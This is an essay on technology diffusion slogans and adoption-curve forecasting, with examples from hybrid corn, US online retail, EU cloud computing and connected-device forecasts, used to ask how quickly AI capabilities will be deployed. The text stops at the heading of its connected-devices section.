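# Do technology diffusion slogans predict how fast AI capabilities get deployed?

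## What the slogans claim, and what they leave out

A diffusion slogan is a short general claim that whatever a technology makes possible will be done, usually with no date given. "Whatever can be done digitally will be" is a typical example. Such slogans appear in business speeches, politics and criticism of technology. People can easily make the same inference about artificial intelligence (AI), concluding that because a model has done a task in a test, firms everywhere will soon have models do it. Whether this inference helps predict how fast AI capabilities come into routine use depends first on what the slogans claim, and their wording varies widely.

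### The slogans and their authors

Early versions of the slogan came from its opponents. At a teach-in in Toronto in October 1965, the Canadian philosopher George Grant attacked the American and Soviet space programmes as the supreme example of the attitude that if a thing can be done, "it must be done and it surely will be done". He complained that people had stopped asking whether technique served any human good. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan criticised the same idea, which he called the "technological imperative". On an American television panel about the Moon landing in July 1969, Bill Moyers credited him with the words "if something can be done it will be done", but in a 1974 text McLuhan wrote "it has to be done". McLuhan's New Sciences' *If it can be done, it must be done*, which gathers these passages, leaves open which of the two men used the phrase first, or whether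 both took it from someone before them.

Grant's sentence contains two claims. "Must" describes a pressure on people, while "will" forecasts what they do. Grant thought the pressure explained the forecast. If nobody asks whether a thing is worth doing, people will do it just because they can. The forecast could therefore fail if the public began asking again. Industry speakers later repeated the forecast but left out Grant's complaint that people had stopped asking.

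Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, gave an especially strong version in his 1995 book *Being Digital*. According to Elon University's collection of internet predictions, he held that an industry's future is "driven almost 100 percent" by whether its product or service can take digital form. If that were right, a forecaster would need to know only that about each industry and could ignore prices, law and customers' habits.

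Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the Swedish telecoms equipment maker Ericsson, added a condition when he told shareholders in April 2010 that "everything that will benefit from such connectivity will be connected", according to Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010). At an industry conference in Orlando in March 2011, he made a similar promise to connect "anything that benefits from being connected", according to RCR Wireless' *Ericsson lays out three forces that will drive 'the networked society'*. The condition makes the claim very hard to refute, because anyone who finds an unconnected object can conclude that connecting it would have brought no benefit. It sounds like a concession to economics, but Vestberg did not specify who has to benefit or whether the benefit has to exceed the cost. He also predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, a figure that can be checked.

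In December 2013 Satya Nadella, who then ran Microsoft's cloud and enterprise business and later became chief executive, made a forecast that was unusual in having a deadline. He wrote that within ten years "nearly everything will become digitized", as eWeek's *Microsoft's Nadella* (2013) reported. The deadline has passed, but the forecast is still hard to mark right or wrong, because Nadella gave no measure for "nearly everything" and "digitized" can mean either that a digital version exists or that most people use it. One of his examples has the same problem. He pointed to AKOL, an Israeli company on whose platform "pretty much everything about food production is now digitized". That may well have been true of the farms on the platform, but it doesn't show how many farms used it.

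The closest match to the sentence about doing things digitally is the German "Alles was digitalisiert werden kann, wird digitalisiert", or "everything that can be digitised will be digitised". Dieter Kempf, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, quoted it in a Berlin speech that Bitkom (2015) published, and credited it to Chancellor Angela Merkel at that year's CeBIT, a computer trade fair. Merkel made a milder claim in an interview the day before the fair opened. According to the transcript from the Bundesregierung, the German federal government, she expected that "Vieles" (much) would come under digital control and that robots would replace much as well. She may have used the stronger wording at the fair itself, but Kempf's account is second-hand. The English sentence has no established author and is best treated as a type of claim that many people have made in their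 own words.

### The steps between "can" and "will"

Paying a household bill by phone shows how much ground these sentences cover in one stride. (The figures in this example are invented.)

A technology is feasible if it can do a task at least once, under some conditions, whatever the cost. An engineer who pays one electricity bill from a handset in a laboratory has shown that paying bills by phone is feasible. A capability is deployed when people use it routinely in real work or daily life, beyond demonstrations or trials. For mobile payments, deployment begins when a bank offers the service and customers pay real bills with it every month. At the 2010 shareholder meeting where Vestberg spoke, a research engineer showed how doctors could monitor a patient's heart remotely over a mobile network. A demonstration of that kind shows that a technology is feasible, but not whether it will be deployed.

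Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to start using a technology. For example, a household adopts phone payment when it first sets up the app. Diffusion is the spread of such decisions through a population over time. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and reaching a given level of use, such as the years from a bank's launch of phone payment until half its customers use it.

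Counting adopters can mislead, because people who have adopted a technology may still do most things the old way. Depth of use is the share of an adopter's relevant activity that uses the technology. Suppose 60% of households have paid a bill by phone, and those households pay 30% of their bills that way. Adoption is 60%, but if all households receive the same number of bills, they pay only 18% of them by phone (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18).

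Adoption may also stop before it reaches everyone. Some people prefer standing orders, some landlords want cash, and some customers don't trust the app. If phone payment levels off at 40% of bills, a better app won't necessarily raise that ceiling, but a change in the law or in landlords' habits might.

Diffusion slogans are the shortest form of feasibility-based extrapolation, which forecasts use mainly from what is technically possible. They leave out the other factors that affect adoption, which can have little to do with the capability itself. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of technology, describes how VideaHealth sold dentists software that finds cavities in X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help with detection, but they were enthusiastic about the coloured overlays on the X-rays, because they could show these to patients, who often leave with a diagnosis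 and never come back for the filling. A forecaster who knew only how well the software found cavities would have missed the reason dentists bought it.

### Three readings of one sentence

With these terms, "whatever can be done digitally will be" separates into three claims that differ in how much they risk.

On the weakest reading, the somewhere reading, the slogan predicts only that someone, somewhere, will do the thing. This adds almost nothing to the claim that the thing is feasible, which already means that somebody can do it under some conditions. The prediction also can't be proved wrong, because if nobody has done the thing yet, a believer can reply that it was not truly possible or that the time has not come. The Elon University collection includes a 1995 prediction of handshakes that swap digital business cards through weak currents in the skin. One working prototype would confirm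 the somewhere reading, even though people still do not routinely exchange their details that way.

The norm reading makes a stronger claim, that the digital method will become the usual way of doing the thing. It can be wrong because use levels off at a low ceiling or because people settle on some other method. In *Technology and History*, Kranzberg (1986) offers several such failures as evidence against the technological imperative. He cites Ruth Schwartz Cowan's finding that communal kitchens were feasible and would have spared mothers much drudgery. Attachment to the idea of the home made them unworkable, and families bought other equipment for their own kitchens, some of which took up more of the mother's time. He also describes a copper-cooled car engine that its designer, Charles Kettering, considered a technical success. It never went into production, because divisions between the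 research engineers and the production staff kept anyone from fixing its faults and the company wanted immediate profit.

Another of Kranzberg's examples has aged differently. In October 1985 he told an audience in Dearborn, Michigan, that they could have stayed home and met by teleconference for less money, but had come anyway for the company and the talk. His observation was sound for 1985 but would have been a poor guide to the following decades, as video meetings became routine. The norm reading has this weakness whenever it lacks a date, because its defenders can always ask for more time and will sometimes be right.

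Read as a deadline, a slogan means that a given share of an activity will be done with the technology by a given date. Planning for AI requires forecasts of this kind, which can be proven wrong on a specific date. A tax office that expects AI to answer most of the public's questions has to decide how many staff to recruit over the next two years. A regulator writing rules for AI in hospitals has to judge whether hospitals will start using it before the rules take effect. A test showing that a model can answer tax questions or read medical scans doesn't settle either decision. If the tax office expects adoption five years too early, it will lose staff it still needs, and if the regulator expects it five years too late, hospitals will have built their routines without the rules.

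### Why the slogans persuade

The slogans have lasted partly because many digital substitutions did happen, and some were drastic. Kempf, citing his own industry, said that communications equipment had employed 200,000 people in Germany fifteen years before his speech and that 20,000 remained after digitalisation. He attributed the whole loss to digitalisation without separating out other causes, such as foreign competition, but people remember a 90% fall even after hearing about the frictions that slow adoption.

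Music is a better-documented success. According to Digitopoly, the MP3 format solved the technical problem of moving songs across networks, and the popularity of the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted it. The market still lacked a legal framework, licences and a workable way to pay. A later format, AAC, came with patent pools and standard licensing terms, which made it a suitable base for Apple's iPod and iTunes. Over the next two decades, streaming services brought licensing, distribution and subscriptions together. Anyone who predicted in Napster's day that music would go digital was right, but that prediction didn't include how long the change would take or that listeners would rent access to a catalogue instead of owning files.

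Kranzberg partly agrees with the slogans. He quotes the historian Lynn White, who wrote that a new device "merely opens a door" and that people are free to stay outside, but he replies that an open door is an invitation. Once people adopt a device, it also shapes their later choices, and they may not be able to go back. So feasibility does raise the odds of use, but probably by less than people assume, because everyone can see the substitutions that succeeded and hardly anyone remembers those that didn't, such as communal kitchens.

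People who repeat the slogans often have their own motives. Ericsson sold network equipment and Microsoft sold cloud services, and both stood to gain if customers believed that connection and digitisation were coming regardless. Zuboff (2019) argues that "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, is not inevitable. It needs digital technology, but economic forces drive it, and one can easily imagine digital technology without it. If she is right, technology may not be the cause even when a practice it makes feasible does spread. Kempf quoted the line about everything that can be digitised, then complained that Germany and Europe were hardly investing in digital technology and asked for faster networks, a single European digital market and compulsory computer science in schools. He was using the prediction as a call to action, and by making these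 demands he effectively admitted that it would not come true unaided.

### Amara's law

The best-known corrective is also a slogan, from Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank. He held that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978 and quotes a 1965 passage from *Libraries of the Future*, in which J.C.R. Licklider already called the idea "a modern maxim". Licklider contrasted one year with five or ten. Bill Gates contrasted two years with ten in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotations site WIST (2023).

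Digitopoly gives a different mechanism for each half of the law. Early on, a product that looks plainly superior in isolation has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the resistance of people with settled routines, which designers rarely anticipate. Later, thousands of firms experiment in parallel, copy what works and build on one another's results, and no single participant could have foreseen the accumulated effects. The column's example is the commercial internet of 2025, which nobody in 1995 could have designed. It attributes both errors to focusing on the technology and neglecting the economic system around it.

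Amara's law improves on "whatever can be done will be done" because it allows for delay, but it can't be used to predict a date. Amara didn't define the length of the short run or the long run, so a forecaster can't tell from the law when to stop lowering expectations and start raising them. Licklider and Gates give numbers of years, but the same numbers for every technology, and neither says by how much people misjudge. The law also assumes that the technology has a long run. Three years after launch, a product delayed by friction and a product that nobody will ever want can have the same low adoption figures, and Amara's law fits both until one of them disappears.

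The column itself says that the long-run impact of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will come from how firms reorganise around them, and that nobody can forecast this. That may be right about effects, but use is easier to forecast. Surveyors can count users every year, and the counts for earlier technologies show how use grew over time, which can help forecasters predict timing.

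## How an adoption curve turns a possibility into a date

Counts of users over time usually trace an S. Use of a new technology grows slowly at first, speeds up, and slows again as it nears its ceiling. The simplest formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

The share is the portion of an activity that people do with the technology at time t, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, and the midpoint, m, is the date when use reaches half of it. The speed, b, sets how steeply the curve climbs. At a speed of 1 per year, use goes from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in about four years, and at 0.1 the same climb takes about forty.

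The S shape follows from one assumption, that the share grows at a rate of b × share × (1 − share/K). Growth is slow at first because the share is tiny. It is fastest at the midpoint, then slows towards the ceiling K, where the term in brackets approaches zero because hardly anyone is left to adopt.

"Whatever can be done digitally will be" doesn't specify the adoption curve's ceiling (K), speed or midpoint. If the speaker means that the digital method will completely replace the old one, he has implicitly set K at 100%, but he still hasn't given a speed or midpoint. Vestberg's prediction of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 fixed one point, but any number of curves can pass through a single point. Amara's law is at least consistent with an S-curve, but it doesn't supply any of the three numbers either.

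### What set the numbers for hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches worked out what determined the three numbers in one well-recorded case, the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Breeders make this seed by crossing specially inbred lines, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the older varieties.

A practical method of breeding hybrid corn dates from 1918. In March 1925 Henry A. Wallace wrote in a farm paper that nobody was selling hybrid seed yet but that the revolution would come within 10 or 15 years. A year later he founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed. He was right about Iowa, where hybrids went from 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Alabama's farmers did not reach a tenth of their eventual level of adoption until about 1948. Wallace's forecast did not specify a place, and the timing differed by more than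 a decade between the two states.

Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Iowa's curve had a speed of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%, while Louisiana's had a speed of 0.45 and a ceiling of 53%. He then looked for the causes of these differences.

The South adopted hybrid corn late partly because its farmers had no good hybrids to plant until the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, and seed producers went first to the areas where corn grew most densely and they could expect to sell the most. The breeding method came from Connecticut, but the commercial business took off in the Midwestern Corn Belt.

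Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where switching was more profitable. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so a farmer on good land gained more bushels per acre, and one with a large corn acreage gained more in total. Two measures of this profit, the yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states and about 70% of the variation in ceilings. Between districts, Griliches could explain only 39% of the variation in ceilings, even after adding a measure of farm capital.

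The adoption ceilings are the hardest part of Griliches's results to reconcile with a diffusion slogan, because many farmers never bought hybrid seed even where it was technically superior. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrid seed's share settled at roughly 30 to 60% on the dry western fringe of the Corn Belt, because it was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Elsewhere, some farmers grew just enough corn for the household, a cow and a few chickens. They had no use for a bigger crop, so they gained little from paying for better seed.

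Griliches acknowledged most of the method's weak points. He estimated each ceiling by eye, trying values of K until the plotted points fell along a straight line. His thesis estimated ceilings of 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi, but by 1960 he expected the South to settle at about 70 to 80%. He warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn could move a ceiling. The statisticians who compiled the acreage figures also had instructions to adjust doubtful data with a growth curve, so some of the smoothness may come from their adjustments. Griliches raised this problem himself and read the agency's correspondence to judge it.

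Griliches also doubted that the numbers would apply to other technologies. In Kansas, hybrid corn returned 300 to 1,000% on the extra cost of the seed, enough to outweigh yearly swings in prices and incomes. A costly machine with a modest advantage might spread much less smoothly. He later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a formula in which time drives adoption. Farmers switched because of profit, and time was only a proxy for the spread of seed and knowledge. A forecaster who applies the curve to another technology therefore has to ask what determines the speed and ceiling of its adoption.

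### Independent adopters and imitators

The logistic curve has no beginning. Going back in time it gets ever closer to zero without reaching it, which is why Griliches had to use the 10% mark as a stand-in for the start. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that does start at a launch date:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and dF/dt is the rate at which it grows. The last bracket, 1 − F, is the fraction who have not yet adopted. Each of them has roughly a chance p per year of adopting independently, perhaps because of an advertisement or their own judgement, plus a chance qF of adopting by imitation, which rises as more people adopt. To turn F into a share of the whole population, the forecaster multiplies it by the ceiling K, so this model, like the logistic, needs a ceiling.

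The shape of the curve depends on the balance between p and q. If p is zero, the equation becomes a logistic curve with speed q. If q is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from there. When q is larger than p, new adoptions peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. For example, if q is 0.4 and p is 0.01 (both invented), the peak comes after nine years. If p is 0.03 instead, it comes after six. The peak therefore moves by three years depending on whether 1% or 3% of the remaining people adopt unprompted each year, which is hard to tell from the first few sales reports.

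Bass modelled first purchases, which can be very small commitments. Griliches showed that hardly any Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Adoption, measured by the share of farmers who had tried the seed, would therefore have been well above depth of use, measured by the share of corn acreage planted with it.

### Lags and depth of use across countries

Hybrid corn spread within one rich country, but Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. Their 2008 draft put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. Because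 the spread is so wide, the average is a poor guide to when a particular technology will reach a particular country. The draft also found that adoption sped up throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers.

These lags measure only how long a country takes to start using a technology. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated this lag from how intensively the country goes on to use the technology. On a chart of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, while lower intensity moves the whole curve down. Their measure of intensity covers both how many producers use the technology and how much each one uses, after allowing for the country's income.

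Across 25 technologies in 139 countries, the estimated adoption lag averaged 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. For each later year of invention, the lag was about 0.8% shorter in Western countries and about 1.1% shorter elsewhere. But while newer technologies reached poorer countries sooner, the gap in how heavily countries used them widened. Non-Western countries on average used a technology at 47% of the Western level, and their relative level was about 0.5% lower for each later year of invention. A forecast based on arrival dates alone would have greatly overestimated use in poorer countries.

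A working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the sample to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones. It found similar results, with an average lag of 41 years and intensity in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. Tonnes of steel or numbers of telephone lines can keep growing with the economy and have no natural maximum. A share of sales can't exceed 100%, so an S-shaped curve is at least a reasonable first attempt at modelling it.

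### One history, two forecasts

Online shopping in the United States shows how much a forecast can depend on the ceiling. The online share of retail sales averaged 2.075% over the four quarters of 2004, based on quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). Nordqvist's *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (2026) reports a share of 17.9% for the third quarter of 2026, citing the Bureau's November release. These two points are enough to fix the speed and midpoint of a logistic curve once the forecaster has chosen the ceiling.

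The calculation starts by rearranging the formula, the same step Griliches took to fit his curves:

ln(share / (K − share)) = b(t − m)

The left-hand side, where ln is the natural logarithm, rises by b every year. With a ceiling of 25%, it is ln(2.075/22.925) = −2.402 in mid-2004 and ln(17.9/7.1) = 0.925 in mid-August 2026. It rises by 3.327 in 22.125 years, so b is 0.1504. By mid-2035, 8.875 years later, it would rise another 1.335 to 2.259 (calculated from unrounded figures). The forecast share is 25 / (1 + e^(−2.259)), or 22.6%.

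With a ceiling of 100%, the two values are ln(2.075/97.925) = −3.854 and ln(17.9/82.1) = −1.523. The speed falls to 0.1054 and the value for mid-2035 is −0.588, which gives a forecast of 100 / (1 + e^0.588), or 35.7%.

| | Ceiling 25% | Ceiling 100% | Official series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (b) | 0.150 | 0.105 | |
| Midpoint (m) | mid-2020 | early 2041 | |
| Online share, 2015 | 8.0% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
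| Online share, 2019 | 11.6% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| Online share, 2022 | 14.4% | 12.4% | 14.4% |
| Online share, mid-2035 | 22.6% | 35.7% | |

Both curves pass through the 2004 and 2026 figures, yet their forecasts for 2035 are 13 percentage points apart. The lower curve has already passed its fastest growth, while the higher one won't reach it for another fifteen years.

The curve with the 100% ceiling is based on the slogan's assumption that all retail sales will eventually move online, with the other numbers taken from past data. It puts half of retail sales online in 2041 and 90% in about 2062. Someone could be right that all shopping would eventually move online and still be wrong by decades about when.

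The figures for the years in between don't show which ceiling is right. Fitting the curve to the 2015 figure as well gives a ceiling of about 35%, but using the 2022 figure instead gives about 25%. Part of the difference comes from the pandemic, a shock that a logistic curve has no term for. The online share jumped from 11.9% to 16.3% in a single quarter of 2020, then drifted down to 14.2% by the spring of 2022.

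The endpoints also come from slightly different versions of the official data. Nordqvist's growth rates imply a share of about 17.1% for the third quarter of 2025, while the series published before the November revision had 16.4%. Lowering the 2026 figure by 0.7 points to match would make the two forecasts for 2035 22.2% and 34.2%. The choice of ceiling affects the forecasts far more than the revision does.

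### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

The problem is worse at the start of a technology's life. Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−b(t − m)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula shrinks to a plain exponential:

share ≈ K × e^(b(t − m))

In this form, a higher ceiling and a later midpoint cancel out in the early years. At a speed of 0.2, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint three and a half years later gives almost exactly the same early figures, so we can use those figures to estimate how fast use is growing but not where the growth will stop.

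Suppose a forecaster in early 2005 had fitted logistic curves to the average online shares for 2000 (0.925%) and 2004. With a ceiling of 25%, the forecast for 2005 would have been 2.52%, and with a ceiling of 100%, it would have been 2.53%. The official average was 2.45%, so that figure would not have helped the forecaster choose between the ceilings. For the third quarter of 2026, the same curves give 23% and 66%. Both are too high because online shopping spread more slowly after 2004 than in the previous four years, and a logistic curve with a fixed speed can't reflect that change.

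Comin and Mestieri ran into a similar limit when they estimated adoption lags. They could not infer when a technology had arrived in a country if their data covered only a part of the curve with no visible bend. They kept about 65% of their technology-country pairs, and most of the implausible estimates they dropped came from data that missed the bend.

The ceiling may also change. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model technologies that each grow logistically towards a ceiling, which rises as related technologies develop. The model is theoretical, but it describes a familiar pattern in computing, where a product can seem to have levelled off until something new gives people a reason to use more of it. A forecaster looking at early adoption figures has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence. Griliches's results suggest estimating the share of potential users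 for whom the technology would be profitable.

### Comparing speeds

People often compare technologies by the number of years each took to reach, say, 100 million users. These comparisons seem to avoid the ceiling problem, but they depend heavily on choices the chart maker may not mention.

Measuring an adoption lag requires choosing a start date. Iowa's farmers reached 90% hybrid corn in 1940. That was 32 years after a breeder first proposed crossing inbred lines, 22 years after the practical method, and about five years after the seed reached farmers in quantity. All three figures are correct, but they make adoption look slow, moderate or very fast. Comin and Mestieri report average lags of 6 years for the internet, counted from 1983, and 14 years for the personal computer, counted from 1973. If they counted from 1969, when engineers linked the first computers on the internet's predecessor,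 the ARPANET, the internet's lag would be 20 years, longer than the personal computer's.

The unit matters as much. A hundred million users were about 5% of the world's population in the late 1920s and are a little over 1% today, so a fixed number is an easier target for a newer product. Someone who opens an app once a month can count as a user, while a household counted as having a car has paid for one. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) compares conversational AI with mobile phones, personal computers and electric vehicles, and finds that AI skipped the usual slow start. But as a proxy for AI's spread, it counts the speakers of every language covered by at least one ready-to-use model. One new model can cover hundreds of languages at once, and their speakers count even if they have never used it. The AI curve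 is good evidence that AI became available quickly, but the phones and computers in the comparison were things people had bought.

The technologies also differ in how much of their infrastructure already existed when they launched. Telephone companies had to run a wire to each house, and cars needed roads. A chatbot reaches people who already own a phone and pay for an internet connection, so counting from its launch leaves out the decades it took to put those in place. It would be fairer to compare the chatbot with other services that people could open on a device they already owned, and to measure each service's users as a share of device owners.

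## Past forecasts for online shopping, cloud computing and connected devices

Companies and regulators often publish forecasts with a number and a year, so anyone can check them later. The market research firm Forrester forecast in its release *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* (1999) that American households would spend more than $184 billion online in 2004. ABI Research, another research firm, forecast 40.9 billion wireless connected devices for 2020 in *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014). In its *Annual Report and Analysis of Competitive Market Conditions* (1995), the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), expected about 54 million mobile phone customers by 2000. Ericsson, the research firm Gartner and the telephone company AT&T also made such forecasts. In the last column, a number above 1 means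 that the forecast was too high.

| Forecaster | Year made | What it predicted | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 1999 | $184 billion of US online retail sales in 2004 | $71 billion | 2.6 |
| Forrester | about 2004 | 12% of US retail sales online in 2010 | 4.5%, on a different definition | 2.7 |
| Forrester | mid-2010s | $480 billion of US online retail sales in 2019 | up to about $640 billion (estimate) | probably below 1 |
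| Gartner | 2010 | 20% of businesses owning no IT assets by 2012 | 17.8% of EU firms bought any cloud service in 2014 | too high, by an unknown amount |
| Ericsson | 2010 | 50 billion connected devices by 2020 | 21.7 billion | 2.3 |
| ABI Research | 2014 | 40.9 billion wireless connected devices in 2020 | 21.7 billion | 1.9 |
| Ericsson | 2015 | 26 billion connected devices by 2020 | 21.7 billion | 1.2 |
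| AT&T | early 1980s | 900,000 US mobile phone subscribers in 2000 | 109 million | 0.008 |
| FCC | 1994 | 54 million US mobile phone customers by 2000 | 109 million | 0.5 |

### Online shopping

In 1999, Forrester forecast that the number of households shopping online would rise from about 17 million to 49 million, and that average spending per household would rise from $1,167 to $3,738 a year. It expected the number of households to then level off at around 50 million, so the forecast depended heavily on each household spending more. Shoppers would have to move from occasional purchases to routine ones such as groceries.

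The first official figure for online sales in 2004 was $69.2 billion, or 1.9% of all retail sales, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *U.S. e-Commerce Keeps Rising* (2005). The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* gives a revised figure of $71 billion, or 2.0%. Forrester's forecast of $184 billion would have been 5.3% of that year's retail sales. The official series did not reach that share until the spring of 2012, so by this measure the forecast was about eight years early. Online sales grew by an average of 26% a year from 2000 to 2004, but Forrester's forecast required growth of about 56% a year from 1999.

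Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. The Census Bureau's retail figures leave out travel agencies and ticket sellers, which it classes as services. Travel agencies and reservation services took 22% of their revenue online in 2004, the highest share of any service industry in the Bureau's survey. Online sales for retail and all the surveyed services together were $130 billion, still 29% below Forrester's forecast, even though that total includes services such as computer systems design that few households buy.

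Forrester's own count of online sales was much higher than the Census Bureau's. In a later release, Forrester put online sales at nearly 7% of retail in 2004 and expected them to more than double, to $316 billion, by 2010, which implies a 2004 figure below $158 billion. By that count, the 1999 forecast was at least 16% too high, compared with about 160% on the Census Bureau's figures. An error of that size would be respectable for a five-year forecast, but this comparison relies on Forrester's own data to judge its forecast.

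The 2010 forecast has the same problem. Forrester expected online sales to reach $316 billion, or 12% of retail, that year, while the official share averaged 4.5%. But Forrester's figures imply total retail sales of about $2.6 trillion, well under the $3.5 trillion that the Census Bureau had already counted in 2004. Because the two percentages are shares of different totals, comparing their growth is fairer than comparing their levels. Forrester expected the online share to grow by a factor of about 1.7 between 2004 and 2010, but the official share grew by a factor of 2.1, so by this measure the forecast was too low.

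By the mid-2010s Forrester was probably underestimating the level as well, by up to a quarter. It forecast that online sales would grow from $334 billion in the year of the forecast to $480 billion by 2019, according to APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester*. The official online share of retail sales averaged 10.6% in 2019, so the forecast would have been right only if total retail sales had been about $4.5 trillion. Quarterly figures from the Census Bureau (2026) add up to $3.5 trillion for 2004 and $7.5 trillion for 2025. Steady growth between those years would put the 2019 total at about $6 trillion, and online sales at about $640 billion. The true figures were probably lower, because prices rose unusually fast after 2020. But a 2019 total of $4.5 trillion would have required retail sales to grow by nearly 9% a year through 2025, which is hard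 to believe.

Forrester also reported that 69% of Americans who used the internet regularly bought products online. Online sales then made up roughly 7% of retail, so most people had adopted online shopping but still did most of their buying in shops.

During the pandemic, the online share of retail sales rose more in the spring of 2020 than in the previous four years combined. It then fell, and in the U.S. Census Bureau series published before the latest revision, it did not pass that peak until the third quarter of 2025. A straight line through the averages for 2015 and 2019 gives 11.3% for the spring of 2020, 13.1% for the spring of 2022 and 16.7% for the third quarter of 2026. The actual shares were 16.3%, 14.2% and 17.9%, so the gap above the line shrank from five points to about one. More than half of the remaining gap comes from the revision. A forecast that treated the spring of 2020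 as the new trend would have been badly wrong, while one made in 2019 by extending the straight line would have been quite accurate.

Online sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $347.3 billion, as Nordqvist reports, nearly twice what Forrester had predicted for the whole of 2004. They grew 10.4% from a year earlier, compared with 5.6% for all retail. Online shops took almost a third of the extra spending, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). If a third of every additional dollar kept going online, the overall share would rise towards a third and never pass it. One year's growth is weak evidence for a ceiling, but it gives little support to the idea that all shopping will move online.

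By 2004, businesses had moved much further into electronic commerce than consumers. Manufacturers took electronic orders for 23.4% of their shipments that year, worth $996 billion, while retailers made 2% of their sales online. Retailers have still not reached the manufacturers' 2004 share. Manufacturers and wholesalers together accounted for 93% of the e-commerce counted by the Census Bureau. Wholesalers relied mostly on electronic data interchange (EDI), which lets firms exchange orders and invoices in a fixed format, often over private networks. Excluding manufacturers' own sales offices, EDI carried 85% of wholesalers' electronic sales. Online shares also varied by product, and internet and mail-order retailers made 59% of their electronics sales and 55% of their book and magazine sales online.

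European figures for the past decade also show adoption growing faster than depth of use. *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, reports that 78% of internet users bought something online in 2025, up from 62% in 2015. Over the same period, the share of business turnover from electronic sales rose only from 16% to 19%. The turnover figure includes sales between firms, so the two measures do not cover the same purchases.

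### Cloud computing

In January 2010 Gartner predicted that one in five businesses would own no IT assets by 2012, CIO Australia reported. One of the trends behind the prediction was cloud computing, in which firms rent software, storage or computing power over the internet. In IT World Canada's *Gartner releases 2010 end user predictions*, Gartner vice-president Leslie Fiering explained that software could now isolate and protect company data on any machine, so firms no longer needed to own the computers their staff used. Service providers were also building data centres secure enough for large organisations to move their systems into. Some of this was already possible, and from that Gartner predicted that a fifth of all businesses would give up their IT assets within about two years.

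Eurostat found that 17.8% of EU enterprises with at least ten staff bought paid cloud services in 2014, two years after Gartner's date, according to EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* (2026). Most of those firms presumably still had their own computers, and so did not meet Gartner's condition of owning no equipment. Some very small firms outside the survey may have met it because their workers bring their own laptops, but Gartner's forecast of 20% of all businesses still looks far too high.

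The share of EU enterprises paying for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, an increase of about three percentage points a year. National shares in 2025 ranged from 79.2% in Finland to 17.8% in Bulgaria, the same as the EU average in 2014.

The cloud services firms buy give a rough idea of how deeply they use the cloud. Among EU enterprises that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85.2% used them for email, about 72% for office software and a similar share for storing files. Far fewer rented computing power to run their own software (28.2%) or used a cloud platform to develop or test applications (26.1%). Renting computing power is the use closest to what Gartner had in mind, because it replaces a firm's own servers. Thirteen years after the deadline, about 15% of all EU enterprises did this, while about 45% had email in the cloud. Even the firms that rented computing power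 may run most of their software on machines they own. Eurostat records whether a firm uses a service, not how much of its computing depends on it.

Fiering expected smaller companies to hand over their infrastructure first and large ones to follow. Eurostat found that 85% of large businesses bought cloud services of some kind in 2025, compared with 52% of small and medium-sized ones. This doesn't quite refute her, because the figures count businesses that buy any cloud service, not how much each has moved. A large company has more departments and so more chances to buy at least one service, while a small one could in principle move everything at once.

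Other predictions on Gartner's list would be harder to score. Gartner predicted that Facebook would become "the hub for social network integration" by 2012, but named no measure that would show whether it had. It also predicted that more than 3 billion adults would be able to transact electronically by 2014, which could come true without anyone buying anything.

### Connected devices

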